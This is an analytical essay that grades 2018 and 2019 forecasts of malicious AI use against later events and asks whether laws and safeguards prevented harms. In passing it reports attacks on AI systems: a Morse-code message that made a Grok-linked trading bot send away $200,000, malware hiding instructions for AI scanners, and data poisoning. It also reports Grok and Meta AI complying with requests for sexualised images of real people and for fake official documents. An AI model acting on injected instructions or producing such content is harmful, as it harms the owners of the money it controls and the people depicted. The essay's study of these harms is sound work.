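The 2018 list grew out of a workshop at Oxford in February 2017 for specialists in AI safety, drones, cybersecurity, autonomous weapons and counterterrorism. Brundage and colleagues looked only about five years ahead. They left out unintended harms, mass unemployment, careless races between AI developers, and conflicts that escalate because autonomous weapons react too fast.

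Brundage and colleagues reasoned from general properties of AI. An efficient AI system does a task faster or more cheaply than a person, so more people can afford an attack. A scalable one can do the task many more times with extra computing power or copies, so each attacker can attack more often. AI also lets attackers stay anonymous and at a distance, which Brundage and colleagues thought would make some people more willing to attack. They pointed out that military drone operators, who still have to watch their targets, often develop post-traumatic stress. Finally, AI systems have weaknesses of their own, so relying on them exposes people to new kinds of attack.

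The scenarios were illustrations, and Brundage and colleagues warned that some might never happen. In one, a cleaning robot follows a ministry's own robots in from the car park, works alongside them, then recognises the finance minister and explodes.

University College London's Dawes Centre for Future Crime invited 31 delegates to the London workshop, held over two days in February 2019. Fourteen were academics, 10 came from government, defence and the police, and 7 came from companies. The organisers had collected examples of AI crime from research, news reports and fiction. Six small groups then sorted the crimes on four measures: harm, profit to the criminal (which could mean money, terror or someone's ruined reputation), achievability, and how hard the crime would be to defeat.

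Each group placed the crimes on a grid shaped like a bell curve, with one square at each end and four in the middle column. This forced the delegates to compare crimes with one another, so the scores don't show whether any crime was likely in absolute terms. The organisers averaged the results and rescaled them so that a typical crime scored zero on each measure. They then combined the four scores:

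severity = min(achievability + difficulty of defeat, harm + profit)

The first sum represents how likely the crime is to succeed, and the second represents how bad it would be. The crime's severity is the lower of the two sums, which keeps a terrible but impractical crime from ranking high. A crime that scores 0.5 on every measure has a severity of 1. A crime that scores 2 for harm and 1 for profit, but −1 for achievability and −0.5 for difficulty of defeat, has a severity of −1.5.

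The organisers wrote that they rated 18 crimes, but they described 20. Greatrix (2020), in *AI enabled future crime*, and the press release *'Deepfakes' ranked as most serious AI crime threat* (2020) also give the number as 20.

### Grades for the London crimes

The panel considered the next 15 years and gave no dates or quantities for particular crimes, so the table grades only whether criminals have used AI in the way the panel described. "Borne out" requires repeated real cases. "Partly borne out" means that the cases are isolated, poorly documented or missing an important feature. All verdicts are provisional until the 15 years end in 2034.

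| Tier | Crime | Verdict | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Audio and video impersonation | Borne out | Cloned bosses, faked celebrities and faked politicians |
| High | Driverless vehicles as weapons | Not borne out so far | No known attack |
| High | Tailored phishing | Partly borne out | Matches human experts in tests; criminal use is poorly measured |
| High | Disrupting AI-controlled systems | Partly borne out | People trick AI agents, but no known attack has cut off power or food this way |
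| High | Large-scale blackmail | Partly borne out | Faked nudes and AI-assisted extortion, but no known mass search of personal data for secrets |
| High | AI-authored fake news | Borne out | More than 2,000 AI-written news sites |
| Medium | Military robots in criminal hands | Not borne out so far | No known case involving autonomous ones |
| Medium | Snake oil (selling fake AI) | Borne out | "Quantum AI" investment scams in many countries |
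| Medium | Data poisoning | Partly borne out | Works in experiments; Russia's Pravda network may be attempting it |
| Medium | Learning-based cyberattacks | Borne out | Spies and criminals use AI agents to enter networks |
| Medium | Autonomous attack drones | Not borne out so far | Criminals use drones, but generally with human pilots |
| Medium | Online eviction (locking people out of services) | Partly borne out | Hijacked Instagram accounts, but no known mass campaign |
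| Medium | Tricking face recognition | Borne out | Fraudsters pass identity checks with deepfakes |
| Medium | Market bombing (crashing markets through trades) | Not borne out so far | Nearest case is a fake photograph |
| Low | Exploiting biased algorithms | Borne out | Pages use AI images to exploit Facebook's recommendations |
| Low | Burglar bots | Not borne out so far | No known case |
| Low | Evading AI detection | Partly borne out | Isolated cases, such as malware with hidden instructions for AI scanners |
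| Low | AI-authored fake reviews | Borne out | American regulators banned them in 2024 |
| Low | AI-assisted stalking | Borne out | Several prosecutions, more for harassment than for tracking |
| Low | Forgery of art and music | Borne out | AI songs under the names of invented artists |

Two of the six crimes in the top tier are borne out and three are partly borne out. In the middle tier, three of the eight are borne out and two are partly borne out. In the bottom tier, four of the six are borne out and one is partly borne out.

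The crimes that worried the panel least have therefore come true most often. The panel ranked crimes by severity and not by likelihood alone, so this doesn't refute its ranking. Impersonation, which it ranked first, has probably done more damage than the whole bottom tier. The gap between the top and bottom tiers also depends on a few debatable verdicts, and moving phishing and blackmail up one grade would close it. Fake reviews were easy to predict because people were already writing them by hand.

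Several middle-tier verdicts rest on small cases. AI Incident Database's *Deepfake technology* page records a false picture of an explosion near the Pentagon in May 2023 that coincided with a brief dip in share prices. The panel had instead imagined a program that learned to crash markets through its own trades. According to Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, someone reportedly used a message in Morse code in May 2026 to make a trading bot linked to the chatbot Grok send away $200,000 in tokens. The bot was not critical infrastructure, but this was a real attack on an AI system that controlled money.

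### Driverless cars and drones

Driverless vehicles were the panel's clearest false alarm so far. Delegates had recent truck and car attacks in Nice, Berlin, London, Barcelona and New York in mind, and thought driverless cars would let one person carry out several attacks without recruiting drivers. They recognised that barriers would stop a driverless car as well as any other, and that an attacker would have to override its safety systems.

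Robotaxis now carry passengers in several cities, so a shortage of vehicles doesn't fully explain the lack of attacks using them. Terrorists seem content with easier methods. Security Management, a magazine for security professionals, counted 45 terrorist attacks and plots in the European Union in 2025, including 15 stabbings and one vehicle ramming. The man who killed 14 people in New Orleans that January drove the truck himself. ICCT, a counter-terrorism research centre in The Hague, noted that the truck was electric and rented through an app, but neither took any skill with AI. The robotaxi cases in Atherton's list are mostly accidents, such as a car that entered a flooded road in San Antonio and was swept into a waterway.

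The drone forecast is harder to grade. bb.lv's *Latvia's Security Police Sounds Alarm* (2026) mentions a Belgian investigation into a plot to use one, and the police expect more. But criminals were already using drones in 2019, and the panel was concerned with drones that could fly themselves.

### Why stalking and forgery ranked low

The organisers said that stalking was extremely damaging, but it ranked low because each case centres on one victim and an offender has no real scope to operate at scale. Their formula made the low ranking hard to correct, because severity was the smaller of two sums: harm plus profit, and achievability plus difficulty of defeat. If stalking scored −2 for harm, 0 for profit, and 1 each for achievability and difficulty of defeat, its severity would be min(2, −2) = −2. If AI then made stalking far easier and raised achievability to 3, the severity would still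 be −2.

Total harm also depends on the number of offenders. A cheap tool can create a hundred thousand stalkers who each terrorise one person, and together they may do more harm than a propagandist who slightly misleads a million people. Sexual deepfakes spread this way. Neither group gave them an entry, although strangers were already making them when the London panel met.

AI has helped stalkers in ways the panel did not describe. In 2025 a Massachusetts man admitted to a long stalking campaign against a university professor, in which he set up chatbots that posed as her and invited strangers to her home. Atherton also lists an allegation that ChatGPT encouraged a Pittsburgh man who was stalking and threatening women.

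Forgery ranked last for both harm and chance of success. The organisers defined it as selling fake art or music under a false author's name, but they discussed only paintings when explaining the low score. They argued that a program could imitate a painter's style on a screen but couldn't make a physical object that would satisfy a gallery. That argument doesn't apply to music, which doesn't need a physical object.

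Deezer, a French streaming service, said in January 2025 that it was receiving about 10,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, a tenth of its new music. A year later the number was about 60,000 a day, or 39%. These tracks drew only about 0.5% of plays in 2025, and Deezer judged up to 85% of those plays fraudulent, meaning programs were playing the songs to earn royalties. Deezer sells software that detects AI music, so it benefits from alarm about the subject.

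Streaming services usually pool their subscription income and divide it according to plays, so fake plays take money from real musicians. In September 2024 American prosecutors charged Michael Smith, of North Carolina, with using bots to play hundreds of thousands of AI-generated songs billions of times and collecting more than $10 million. According to the indictment, Smith began working with the head of an AI music company in 2018, the year before the London panel met. This kind of forgery doesn't have to fool a human listener, let alone an expert, because bots play the songs.

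The panel was wrong about whether the crime would work, but it may have been right to rate the harm low, since $10 million over several years is small compared with the $893 million in AI-linked losses that Americans reported in 2025.

### The 19 scenarios of 2018

Brundage and colleagues sorted their scenarios into digital, physical and political threats but did not rank them. Their definition of malicious use includes use by governments and armies, and the grades below are based on the same definition.

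| Domain | Borne out | Partly borne out | Not borne out so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital (8) | 4: automated deception of victims, finding software flaws, hacking, and chores such as writing ransom demands | 4: floods of human-like traffic, choosing victims by wealth, attacks on AI products, copying a company's model | 0 |
| Physical (5) | 1: attacks that continue without contact with the attacker | 4: terrorist use of commercial AI, skilled attacks by unskilled people, one person controlling many weapons, swarms | 0 |
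| Political (6) | 2: automated surveillance of dissent, fake videos of leaders | 3: finding influential people to manipulate, swamping information channels, steering what platforms recommend | 1: personalised disinformation for swing voters |

Only one of the 19 forecasts has failed outright, partly because most are broad enough for a single case to count as partial success. The dates were less accurate. By February 2023, five years after publication, only surveillance and fake videos of leaders had clearly arrived. However, the five-year limit applied only to the technology, and the University of Cambridge's *Global AI experts sound the alarm* presented the list as a warning about the coming decade. Automated hacking had not clearly arrived by 2023, but it did arrive before the decade's end in 2028.

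The verdicts on digital threats will remain somewhat uncertain. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites growing evidence that attackers use AI, but cautions that incident reports are rarely enough to say confidently that AI caused a trend.

The physical threats have mostly appeared in war rather than among the lone attackers who worried Brundage and colleagues most. In Ukraine, some drones can finish an attack after jamming cuts them off from their pilots. Civilian attackers have mainly used AI for advice. Atherton lists cases of people reportedly consulting ChatGPT before a school stabbing in Finland and a mass shooting at Florida State University.

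Brundage and colleagues imagined bots swamping information channels with so much false or distracting material that people couldn't find what they needed. On 20 February 2023, the science-fiction magazine Clarkesworld stopped accepting stories after receiving about 500 written by machines that month, alongside about 700 written by people. In January 2026, the maintainers of curl, a widely used piece of free software, ended their cash rewards for reporting security flaws because AI-generated reports were wasting their time. The scenario was unusually accurate about the effect but largely wrong about the motive, since the senders in both cases wanted money and did not mean to block anyone. A closer match is an AI tool, reportedly backed by the tobacco company Philip Morris, that generated responses opposing stricter European tobacco rules.

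The scenario about personalised messages to swing voters has been the least accurate. No documented campaign has changed votes in this way, and tailoring arguments to each person barely helped in the large 2025 experiment on political persuasion.

### Harms on neither list

To find harms the forecasters missed, a grader has to start with recorded harms and look for them on the lists, because checking each forecast against events only covers the harms they listed.

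The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near-harms, groups news reports about the same event into one incident. By March 2026 it held 5,499 reports of 1,366 incidents, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The OECD monitor, which collects news stories automatically and includes hazards that have not yet caused harm, lists about 19,349 entries. These totals depend too much on the counting method to measure how much harm AI causes.

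The trend in incidents is also hard to interpret. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) gives annual totals of 149 incidents for 2023, 233 for 2024 and 362 for 2025, and calls them severe underestimates. Some of the growth must come from more use of AI and more press attention. Atherton warns that editors' choices also create clusters. Of the 25 political incidents in his list for May to July 2026, 14 come from Kosovo because he searched its local press.

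MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* sorts the database by type of risk. Malicious actors account for 35% of all incidents and 57% of those in 2025, and 329 of the 426 malicious incidents involve fraud, scams or targeted manipulation. Both expert groups would have recognised most of these. Language models do the sorting and may be about as good at it as people, but people aren't very reliable at judging incidents. In MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts rated the severity of ten incidents and their agreement score was only 0.31, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

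Atherton's 148 incidents fall into ten groups. Three groups, with 63 incidents, largely match the lists: scams, political manipulation, and attacks or failures involving AI agents. Five groups, with 65 incidents, are mostly absent from both lists: sexual images, false material in formal records, dangerous chatbot conversations, accidents with robots and vehicles, and economic harms such as unfair hiring. The remaining two groups, with 20 incidents, are mixed. They include wrongful arrests after mistaken face recognition, whereas the experts had worried about criminals fooling the software.

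For *RealHarm*, Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues (2025) reviewed more than 700 incidents of failures by text chatbots and similar products, and kept the 68 for which they could find the actual conversation. More than a third involved misinformation or invented facts. They attributed 76% of the incidents to flaws in the model, 9% to technical faults and only 15% to deliberate abuse. Their figures cover harm to the company running the chatbot, such as bad publicity, so they leave out most fraud and nearly all deepfakes. One case resembled the London panel's market bombing, though no criminal was involved. Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value after its chatbot Bard made a factual error in a promotional video.

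Most of these omissions arose because the experts were asked about, or chose to study, people who meant to do harm. A chatbot that invents a court case or encourages a suicidal teenager has no such intent. But anyone who used the lists as a general guide to AI's dangers would have missed those harms. Time reported in January 2026 that incidents from people's conversations with chatbots had increased in 2025, while reports of AI-generated misinformation and discrimination had fallen.

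The databases also have large gaps. The MIT AI Risk Repository counts very few cyberattacks, and no more than three social, economic or environmental incidents in any year. Spying rarely makes the news, and slower hiring is not a single event that a journalist can report.

Cheating in schools and universities is also on neither list, although it is deliberate and the London organisers allowed acts that were not yet crimes. Bender and colleagues did mention machine-written term papers in 2021. In 2025 The Guardian asked British universities for their records and found nearly 7,000 proven cases of cheating with AI in 2023–24, or 5.1 per 1,000 students, up from 1.6 the year before. Many more cases probably go unnoticed. Researchers at the University of Reading submitted ChatGPT's answers to online exams under the names of 33 invented students, and markers failed to flag 94% of the submissions.

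It is less clear that students cheat more than they used to. In surveys by Stanford researchers, 60% to 70% of American high-school students admitted to cheating recently, both before and after ChatGPT's release, so AI may have replaced other methods. Attempts to catch cheats have also hurt honest students. In 2023 Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford ran 91 English-test essays by non-native speakers through seven AI detectors. On average, the detectors wrongly labelled 61% of the essays as machine-written.

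## Did the warnings prevent some of the harms?

If a warning leads people to stop a harm, the forecast looks like a false alarm afterwards. In June 2019, Adam Schiff told social media companies to write their rules before viral deepfakes polluted the 2020 election. The companies wrote rules, and the deepfakes did not appear. Meneses credited the warnings, but the deepfakes would also have been absent if propagandists had never wanted to use them.

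An election without a damaging deepfake is weaker evidence against a high-risk theory if safeguards were in place. Suppose the chance of such a deepfake is 60% without safeguards and 20% with them under the high-risk theory, and 5% either way under a sceptical theory. For someone who starts out thinking the two theories equally likely, an election with no damaging deepfake lowers confidence in the high-risk theory to about 30% if there were no safeguards, but only to about 46%, or 0.80 ÷ (0.80 + 0.95), if there were. Any forecaster could use this reasoning to excuse a failed forecast, so the claim that safeguards prevented harm needs its own evidence. The best evidence would be that places, tools or years without a safeguard had more harm.

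### What governments and companies did

Route Fifty's *States Try to Stop Political Deepfake Videos* (September 2019) reported that Texas had become the first American state to criminalise political deepfake videos. California and Virginia also passed deepfake laws that year. Ugwuoke and Sanfilippo analysed 319 state bills from 2019 to 2024 in *The Current Landscape of Deepfake Legislation in the United States* (2025).

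| Date | Response | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | Texas election law | Bans deepfake videos meant to hurt a candidate or sway a vote in the 30 days before an election |
| October 2019 | California laws | Restrict deceptive fakes of candidates in the 60 days before an election; let victims of sexual deepfakes sue |
| January to February 2020 | Rules at Facebook, Twitter and YouTube | Remove or label some deceptive manipulated media |
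| June 2020 | Controlled access to GPT-3 | Lets OpenAI approve users and cut them off |
| February 2024 | US ruling on robocalls | Applies existing limits on artificial voices to AI voices |
| February 2024 | Accord signed by 20 technology companies in Munich | Promises to detect and label deceptive AI content about elections |
| May 2025 | US Take It Down Act | Makes it a crime to publish intimate images, real or fake, without consent; makes platforms remove them on request, from May 2026 |
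| December 2026 | EU ban on nudification apps | Bans AI tools for undressing people in pictures, from 2 December |

A forecast can help prevent the harm it predicts only if people act before the harm arrives. The election laws, the platform rules, the controls on GPT-3 and the Munich accord came early enough. The robocall ruling came 18 days after the fake Biden call, the Take It Down Act more than seven years after the Reddit face-swaps, and the EU ban after people had publicly used Grok to undress women in photos. These later measures may reduce future harm, but they can't explain why an earlier forecast failed.

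### Image models with and without safeguards

In *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025), Kamachee, Casper and colleagues compare two similar image generators released in 2022 under very different conditions. OpenAI released DALL·E 2 in April. It kept the model on its own computers, removed explicit pictures from the training data, and blocked explicit requests and celebrities' names. Kamachee and colleagues know of no large-scale use of it to make sexual images of particular people. In August, Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, which users could download, and they could switch off its safety filter by editing the code. By 2025, according to *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), the model-sharing site Civitai held more than 34,000 add-on models labelled as imitating a "celebrity", with almost 15 million downloads. Of the 100 most downloaded, 97 imitated identifiable women.

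Stability AI's releases also provide something close to an experiment. The company removed adult content from the training data for version 2 in November 2022, users complained, and the next major version, SDXL, could generate pornography well again. Kamachee and colleagues counted the modified versions of each model on Civitai and reported the ratio of pornographic to non-pornographic ones. Dividing the count by the ratio gives a rough estimate of the number of non-pornographic versions.

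| Version | Pornographic models | Ratio to other models | Other models, implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1 (2022) | 37,075 | 0.49 | about 75,700 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 (2022) | 186 | 0.20 | about 930 |
| SDXL (2023) | 19,015 | 0.69 | about 27,600 |

The number of pornographic models fell by 99.5% between versions 1 and 2, but the number of other models fell by almost 99%, so most of the drop reflects how few people used version 2 for anything. Version 2's filter may be one reason people avoided it, in which case those who wanted pornography probably stayed with version 1, which they could still download. The ratio of pornographic models to other models is better evidence of the filter's effect, and it fell by more than half. But it covers all pornography, including pictures of invented people, so we can't conclude from it that fewer women became victims.

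Kamachee and colleagues reply that a safeguard can help without being universal, because each extra step puts some people off. Events on Civitai give them some support. In May 2025, under pressure from new laws and payment companies, the site banned models that imitate real people. Users copied more than 5,000 of these to another site, Hugging Face, where some stayed up for nearly five months. The copied models amount to about a seventh of the 34,000 celebrity models, though the two counts come from different sources and more copies probably exist elsewhere.

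### Grok before and after the restrictions

Keeping a model on a company's own computers protects people only if the company restricts how they use it. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reported that Grok posted 311,762 images on X in the nine days before 31 December 2025 and more than 4.4 million in the next nine. X limited image-making to paying users on 8 January. A week later it said that nobody could ask Grok's X account for pictures of real people in revealing clothes. The number of images fell sharply after the first change, and monitoring groups quoted in CP24's *Elon Musk's Grok appears to modify image generation after outcry* (2026) saw fewer bikini pictures. The law also had some influence on what the software would do, since the statement DW quoted promised to block such images "in those jurisdictions where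 it's illegal".

In early January, AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) reported that 53% of images showed people in minimal clothing. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou's *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026) sampled Grok's public replies from 19 February to 27 March and found that Grok had made a sexualised picture of a real person without consent in about 3% of roughly 50,000 conversations that produced an image.

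The true fall was smaller than those two figures suggest, because AI Forensics counted anyone in minimal clothing, while Fontana and colleagues counted only cases in which Grok complied with a user's request for a sexualised image of a real person. Fontana and colleagues also could not see Grok's separate app and website, which X's January restrictions did not cover. About 23% of the targets they found were private individuals, so the restrictions did not end the abuse.

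Other companies' behaviour in the same weeks is better evidence. Several of them offered image editors, and none is known to have produced anything similar. Fortune (2026) reported about 6,700 sexualised images an hour from Grok, against an average of 79 for five leading sexual-deepfake sites. Apparently, many people who would never look for a specialist site used a tool they already had. If so, refusals by ordinary chatbots had been preventing a great deal of abuse. OpenAI, at least, had built such refusals into DALL·E 2 after years of public worry about misuse.

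### Sexual deepfakes after the Take It Down Act

*Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) is the most careful study of a law's effect. The House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act on 28 April 2025, and MrDeepfakes, one of the largest sites for sexual deepfakes, closed a week later. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro treated the two as a single event and looked at three other forums. They compared each deepfake section with a "synthetic control", a weighted mix of the forum's other pornographic sections that had followed a similar path before the event. Their estimate of the effect is any gap that opened between the section and its control afterwards.

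Compared with their controls, one forum's deepfake section gained about 737 posts a week, another forum's AI section gained about 103, and a 4chan board for sexual requests gained about 3,300. In a sample of opening posts from the 4chan board, 86% asked for fake sexual images. Some of the increase was probably migration from MrDeepfakes, but that site had averaged only about 130 posts a week over its lifetime, so its users are unlikely to account for all of it.

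The result is good evidence against a quick fall but much weaker evidence that the law made things worse. The comparison sections did not depend on AI, so any improvement in AI tools during 2025 would look like an effect of the law. The rise on the first forum began in March, around a British deadline for websites to assess illegal content. The data also end in September 2025, eight months before American platforms had to start removing images on request, so the study tests the threat of the law and not its enforcement.

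### Election laws and company refusals

Nobody seems to have published a similar comparison of states with and without election deepfake laws. According to the R Street Institute, a think tank that is wary of such laws, 26 states had them by 2026, up from five in 2023, but their deterrent effect was "nearly impossible to measure". Tech Policy Press' *Regulating Election Deepfakes* found that hardly anyone had used the laws in the 2024 campaign. According to Ballotpedia's *Deepfake policy in the United States, 2019-Present*, a judge blocked California's stricter law of September 2024 after 15 days.

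Texas has had its law longest, and its Senate candidate James Talarico was among the most deepfaked in the country. The law applies only to the last 30 days before an election, the period that worried Chesney and Citron. It may have deterred some last-minute fakes, but campaigns could avoid it by starting early. *AI ads skewed Talarico's words and positions* (Tuquero, 2026) reports that one conservative group posted six AI ads about him in June, nearly five months before the vote. Talarico won anyway, and *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026) reports that some Republican strategists thought their side was still learning how to use AI ads. Similarly, after social media platforms stopped carrying political ads in Hungary, the governing party, Fidesz, flooded the platforms with ordinary posts, according to EDMO's *Hungary's 2026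 election*.

The robocall ruling has a better record, since no similar call is known from the rest of the 2024 campaign, but this is weak evidence that the ruling worked. There was only one such call in roughly the first year of cheap voice cloning. At that rate, the chance of seeing none in the nine months between the ruling and the election is about 47% (e^−0.75), even if the ruling had no effect.

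Researchers have tested the companies' promises more often than the laws. In March 2024, weeks after the Munich accord, *Fake Image Factories* (Center for Countering Digital Hate, 2024) found that four image generators produced election disinformation in 41% of tests. Midjourney, which had not signed the accord, had the highest rate, 65%, so the other three averaged about 33%. The test included only one company that had not signed, which is too few to show that signing helped.

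A refusal rate is also only part of what matters. The share of harmful images that refusals prevent is

*m* × *r* × (1 − *d*)

where *m* is the share of attempts that go through the tools in question, *r* is the share of those that the tools refuse, and *d* is the share of refused users who succeed some other way. If half of all attempts go through these tools, the tools refuse 59%, and half of the refused users go elsewhere, refusals prevent about 15% of the harm. The tests measure only *r*. OpenAI and Meta said that their tools had rejected hundreds of thousands of requests for pictures of the 2024 candidates, but that figure shows neither how many requests were jokes nor how many users went elsewhere.

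Some companies have since loosened their safeguards. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) described repeated tests by the Brennan Center, a policy institute in New York. By October, Google's Gemini no longer put a visible watermark on its pictures, and Meta AI produced a fake executive order on postal voting that it had refused to make in April. ChatGPT had become stricter and drew cartoons instead. The Brennan Center tested only what the tools would make. It did not compare the fakes that circulated from each tool, which could have shown whether the changes mattered.

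### Two explanations for the quiet of 2024

Daniel Schiff of Purdue University, who helped build a database of political deepfakes, told Tuquero (*‘Not the AI election’*, 2024) that detection, public awareness and outright bans all mattered. Meta made political advertisers disclose their use of AI, TikTok labelled some AI content automatically, and OpenAI barred campaigns from using its products.

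The case that warnings prevented some harms is stronger if it includes campaigns' fear of embarrassment. An eight-country survey cited in *Don't Panic Yet* found that 84% of people worried about AI being used to make fake content, and years of warnings had probably helped to create the public dislike that made campaigns wary in 2024. Spending on AI ads rose sharply as that wariness faded in 2025 and 2026. This is consistent with embarrassment having held campaigns back, although the tools also improved greatly in those two years.

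Paul Barrett, who had expected deepfakes of candidates in 2020, told Tuquero that generative AI "turned out not to be necessary to mislead voters" in 2024. Sceptics can also point to a Russian network that hired an actor and staged a video to accuse Kamala Harris of a hit-and-run, although no safeguard could have stopped it from running an open model on its own computers. The 2018 midterms passed without a notable deepfake before any of the laws or platform rules existed. Demand can also explain the recent growth, since FiftyPlusOne suggests that AI ads serve mainly to excite a candidate's existing supporters online.

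The sceptics explain 2018 and 2020 better. The evidence for 2024 is mixed, because American intelligence officials listed restrictions on AI tools and the risk of detection among the obstacles foreign propagandists faced. In *What happened to the ‘AI election’?* (Parsons), David Evan Harris of the University of California, Berkeley, pointed out that it took about two years to learn what had happened in the 2016 election, and that a full account of 2024 may never appear.

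Safeguards probably matter more for sexual deepfakes than for propaganda. Refusals stop people who want something but won't work for it. The Grok case showed that very many people will use AI to make pictures of undressed women if it is easy. State propagandists have budgets and staff, and can use another tool if one refuses.

### When prevention may be credited

A forecast of a harm that did not happen can be excused on grounds of prevention if it meets all of these conditions:

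- People put a safeguard in place before the harm was due, and the warning was one of their reasons.
- The safeguard blocked the route that the forecast described.
- The harm was clearly greater in a comparable place, tool or period without the safeguard.
- The harm did not simply move somewhere else.

If a forecast meets all the conditions, its grade changes from "not borne out" to "not judgeable". It can't become "borne out", because the event did not occur. A forecast that meets only some of the conditions keeps its original grade.

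Adam Schiff's warning about 2020 meets the first condition but fails the third, because the 2018 election was just as quiet without protections. The warning remains a false alarm. Prevention is no defence of Rebecca Crootof's side of the 2018 bet, because almost nothing was in place to prevent a deepfake. McGuffie and Newhouse's forecast of large-scale radicalisation also keeps its grade, because OpenAI's controls did not cover the unrestricted models they were worried about.

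## Which sources and ways of reasoning did best?

The grade tables on elections, denial, sexual deepfakes, propaganda, crime, jobs and language models contain 41 forecasts from about 30 documents. The harm occurred as forecast in 22 cases, occurred partly in 14, and has not occurred so far in 4. One forecast cannot be judged. These are enough forecasts to compare sources and styles of reasoning roughly, but not to rank them confidently.

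A job forecast counts here as borne out if it picked the right occupations, whether or not employment in them fell. Two forecasts that have held only in experiments count as partly borne out. The counts exclude the 2018 and 2019 threat lists because their 39 entries come from only two documents and would make up almost half the total.

### Who forecast well

| Source | Forecasts | Borne out | Partly | Not so far | Not judgeable | Timing right, where judgeable |
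|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academics and research institutes | 26 | 12 | 10 | 3 | 1 | 2 of 7 |
| AI companies | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 of 2 |
| Security firms | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 of 2 |
| Consultancies and business bodies | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 2 |
| Police | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 of 2 |
| Victims' organisations | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | None judgeable |
| Politicians | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 of 1 |

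Reporters have no row because they mostly passed on experts' forecasts or made up scenarios that they declined to predict.

AI companies and the police have perfect records, but their forecasts were easy to fulfil. Both police forecasts come from one notice, in which the FBI defined synthetic content as the "broad spectrum of generated or manipulated digital" material. Almost any doctored image fits that definition. The academics' three clear failures were riskier forecasts that people would give up on the truth, stop trusting video, or turn to extremism in large numbers.

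Seven forecasts were right about timing, but this is less impressive than it looks because six of them described something that had already begun. The exception is the forecast by Brundage and colleagues that criminals would impersonate people with synthetic speech, which probably came true a year later.

Forecasters did worst on scale. Excluding the job forecasts, which have no grade for scale, only 6 of 34 forecasts were specific enough about it to judge. One was right, one was partly right, and four overestimated it.

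### Which reasoning worked

| Style of reasoning | Forecasts | Borne out | Partly | Not so far | Not judgeable | Timing right, where judgeable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extending observed abuse or harm | 13 | 12 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 6 of 7 |
| Offender's costs and incentives | 7 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 of 4 |
| Task-by-task matching | 6 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | None judgeable |
| Extrapolating capability | 8 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 of 2 |
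| Panel rankings and surveys | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 2 |
| Scenario writing | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | None judgeable |
| Analogy with a recent event | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 of 1 |

How forecasters reasoned seems to matter more than where they worked. Academics were right in all four forecasts that extrapolated from a harm already happening, but fully right in only 8 of their other 22.

People who extrapolated from existing abuse did better than people who expected a repeat of the 2016 American election, but only two forecasts in the tables rely on 2016, Adam Schiff's and Renée DiResta's. Three of the 15 forecasts in the two groups were not fully borne out, including both 2016 forecasts. If the style of reasoning made no difference, the chance that both would be among those three is 3 in 105, or about 3%. Some documents contain several forecasts, and counting each document once raises the chance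 to 3 in 55, or about 5%. Most of the other warnings inspired by 2016 failed in a different way, because they were too vague to grade.

The advantage is real but comes partly from the ease of the task, since a forecast that a spreading abuse will continue comes true unless someone stops it. The same forecasters were much less reliable about who would be involved. They were fully right in only 5 of the 12 cases that could be judged, because the abuse kept reaching people they had not thought of. Extrapolating also works badly from a single case, as when Forrester went from one fraud to $250 million. This method can't predict a harm without a precedent, such as the drop in hiring of young office workers.

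### Costs, capability and timing

There is too little evidence to settle whether attention to offenders' costs predicts timing better than attention to what the technology can do, as one might expect it to. One of the four dated forecasts about costs was right, and neither of the two about capability was, but all four cost forecasts come from Brundage and colleagues.

Reasoning from costs helped with a narrower question. Tim Hwang's cost argument correctly implied little trouble from generated video in the 2018 and 2020 elections, but it did not show when that would change. Suppose a generated video cost 100 times as much as an edited one in mid-2019 (an invented figure), and its price then halved every eight months, about the rate at which the cost of training a model like GPT-2 fell. The two prices would have met after about four and a half years, around the end of 2023. Nobody published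 such a calculation, but it shows that forecasting a date requires considering both how offenders choose their methods and how fast the technology improves.

Six of the eight capability forecasts gave no date or one too distant to test. Two of these six, including OpenAI's list of misuses, later came true, and one came partly true. The other three, the academics' claims about public reaction, have not come true so far. The forecasts were more accurate about what people could do with the technology than about how others would respond.

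When a forecast with no date fails, its defenders can always say it was early. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies political forecasting, has heard this defence many times, and the Long Now Foundation's summary of one of his talks (2007) includes the phrase "proved right later". Confidence in such a forecast should fall gradually as time passes without the predicted effect. Suppose a reader in 2020 gave McGuffie and Newhouse's forecast of large-scale radicalisation an even chance of being right, and thought that a correct forecast had a 50% chance of showing its effect within five years. After six years without the effect, the reader's confidence should fall to about 30%. It should fall less if the effect would be hard to detect, as this one would.

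### An essay that named the years

In August 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, then at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation, published *What 2026 looks like*, a story about the next five years of AI (Kokotajlo, 2021). He wrote the most plausible history of 2022 he could think of, assumed it had happened, and continued the story from there, year by year, up to 2026. He wrote it for a workshop on scenarios and hoped that writing out the details would force him to notice what did not make sense.

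This method makes the whole story very unlikely to be right. If each year has a 50% chance of being roughly right given the years before it, the chance that all five are right is about 3% (0.5⁵). Kokotajlo expected reality to diverge from his scenario quickly, and invited critics to show him a scenario from 2021 that was equally detailed and more accurate.

| Claim | Year in the essay | What happened |
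|---|---|---|
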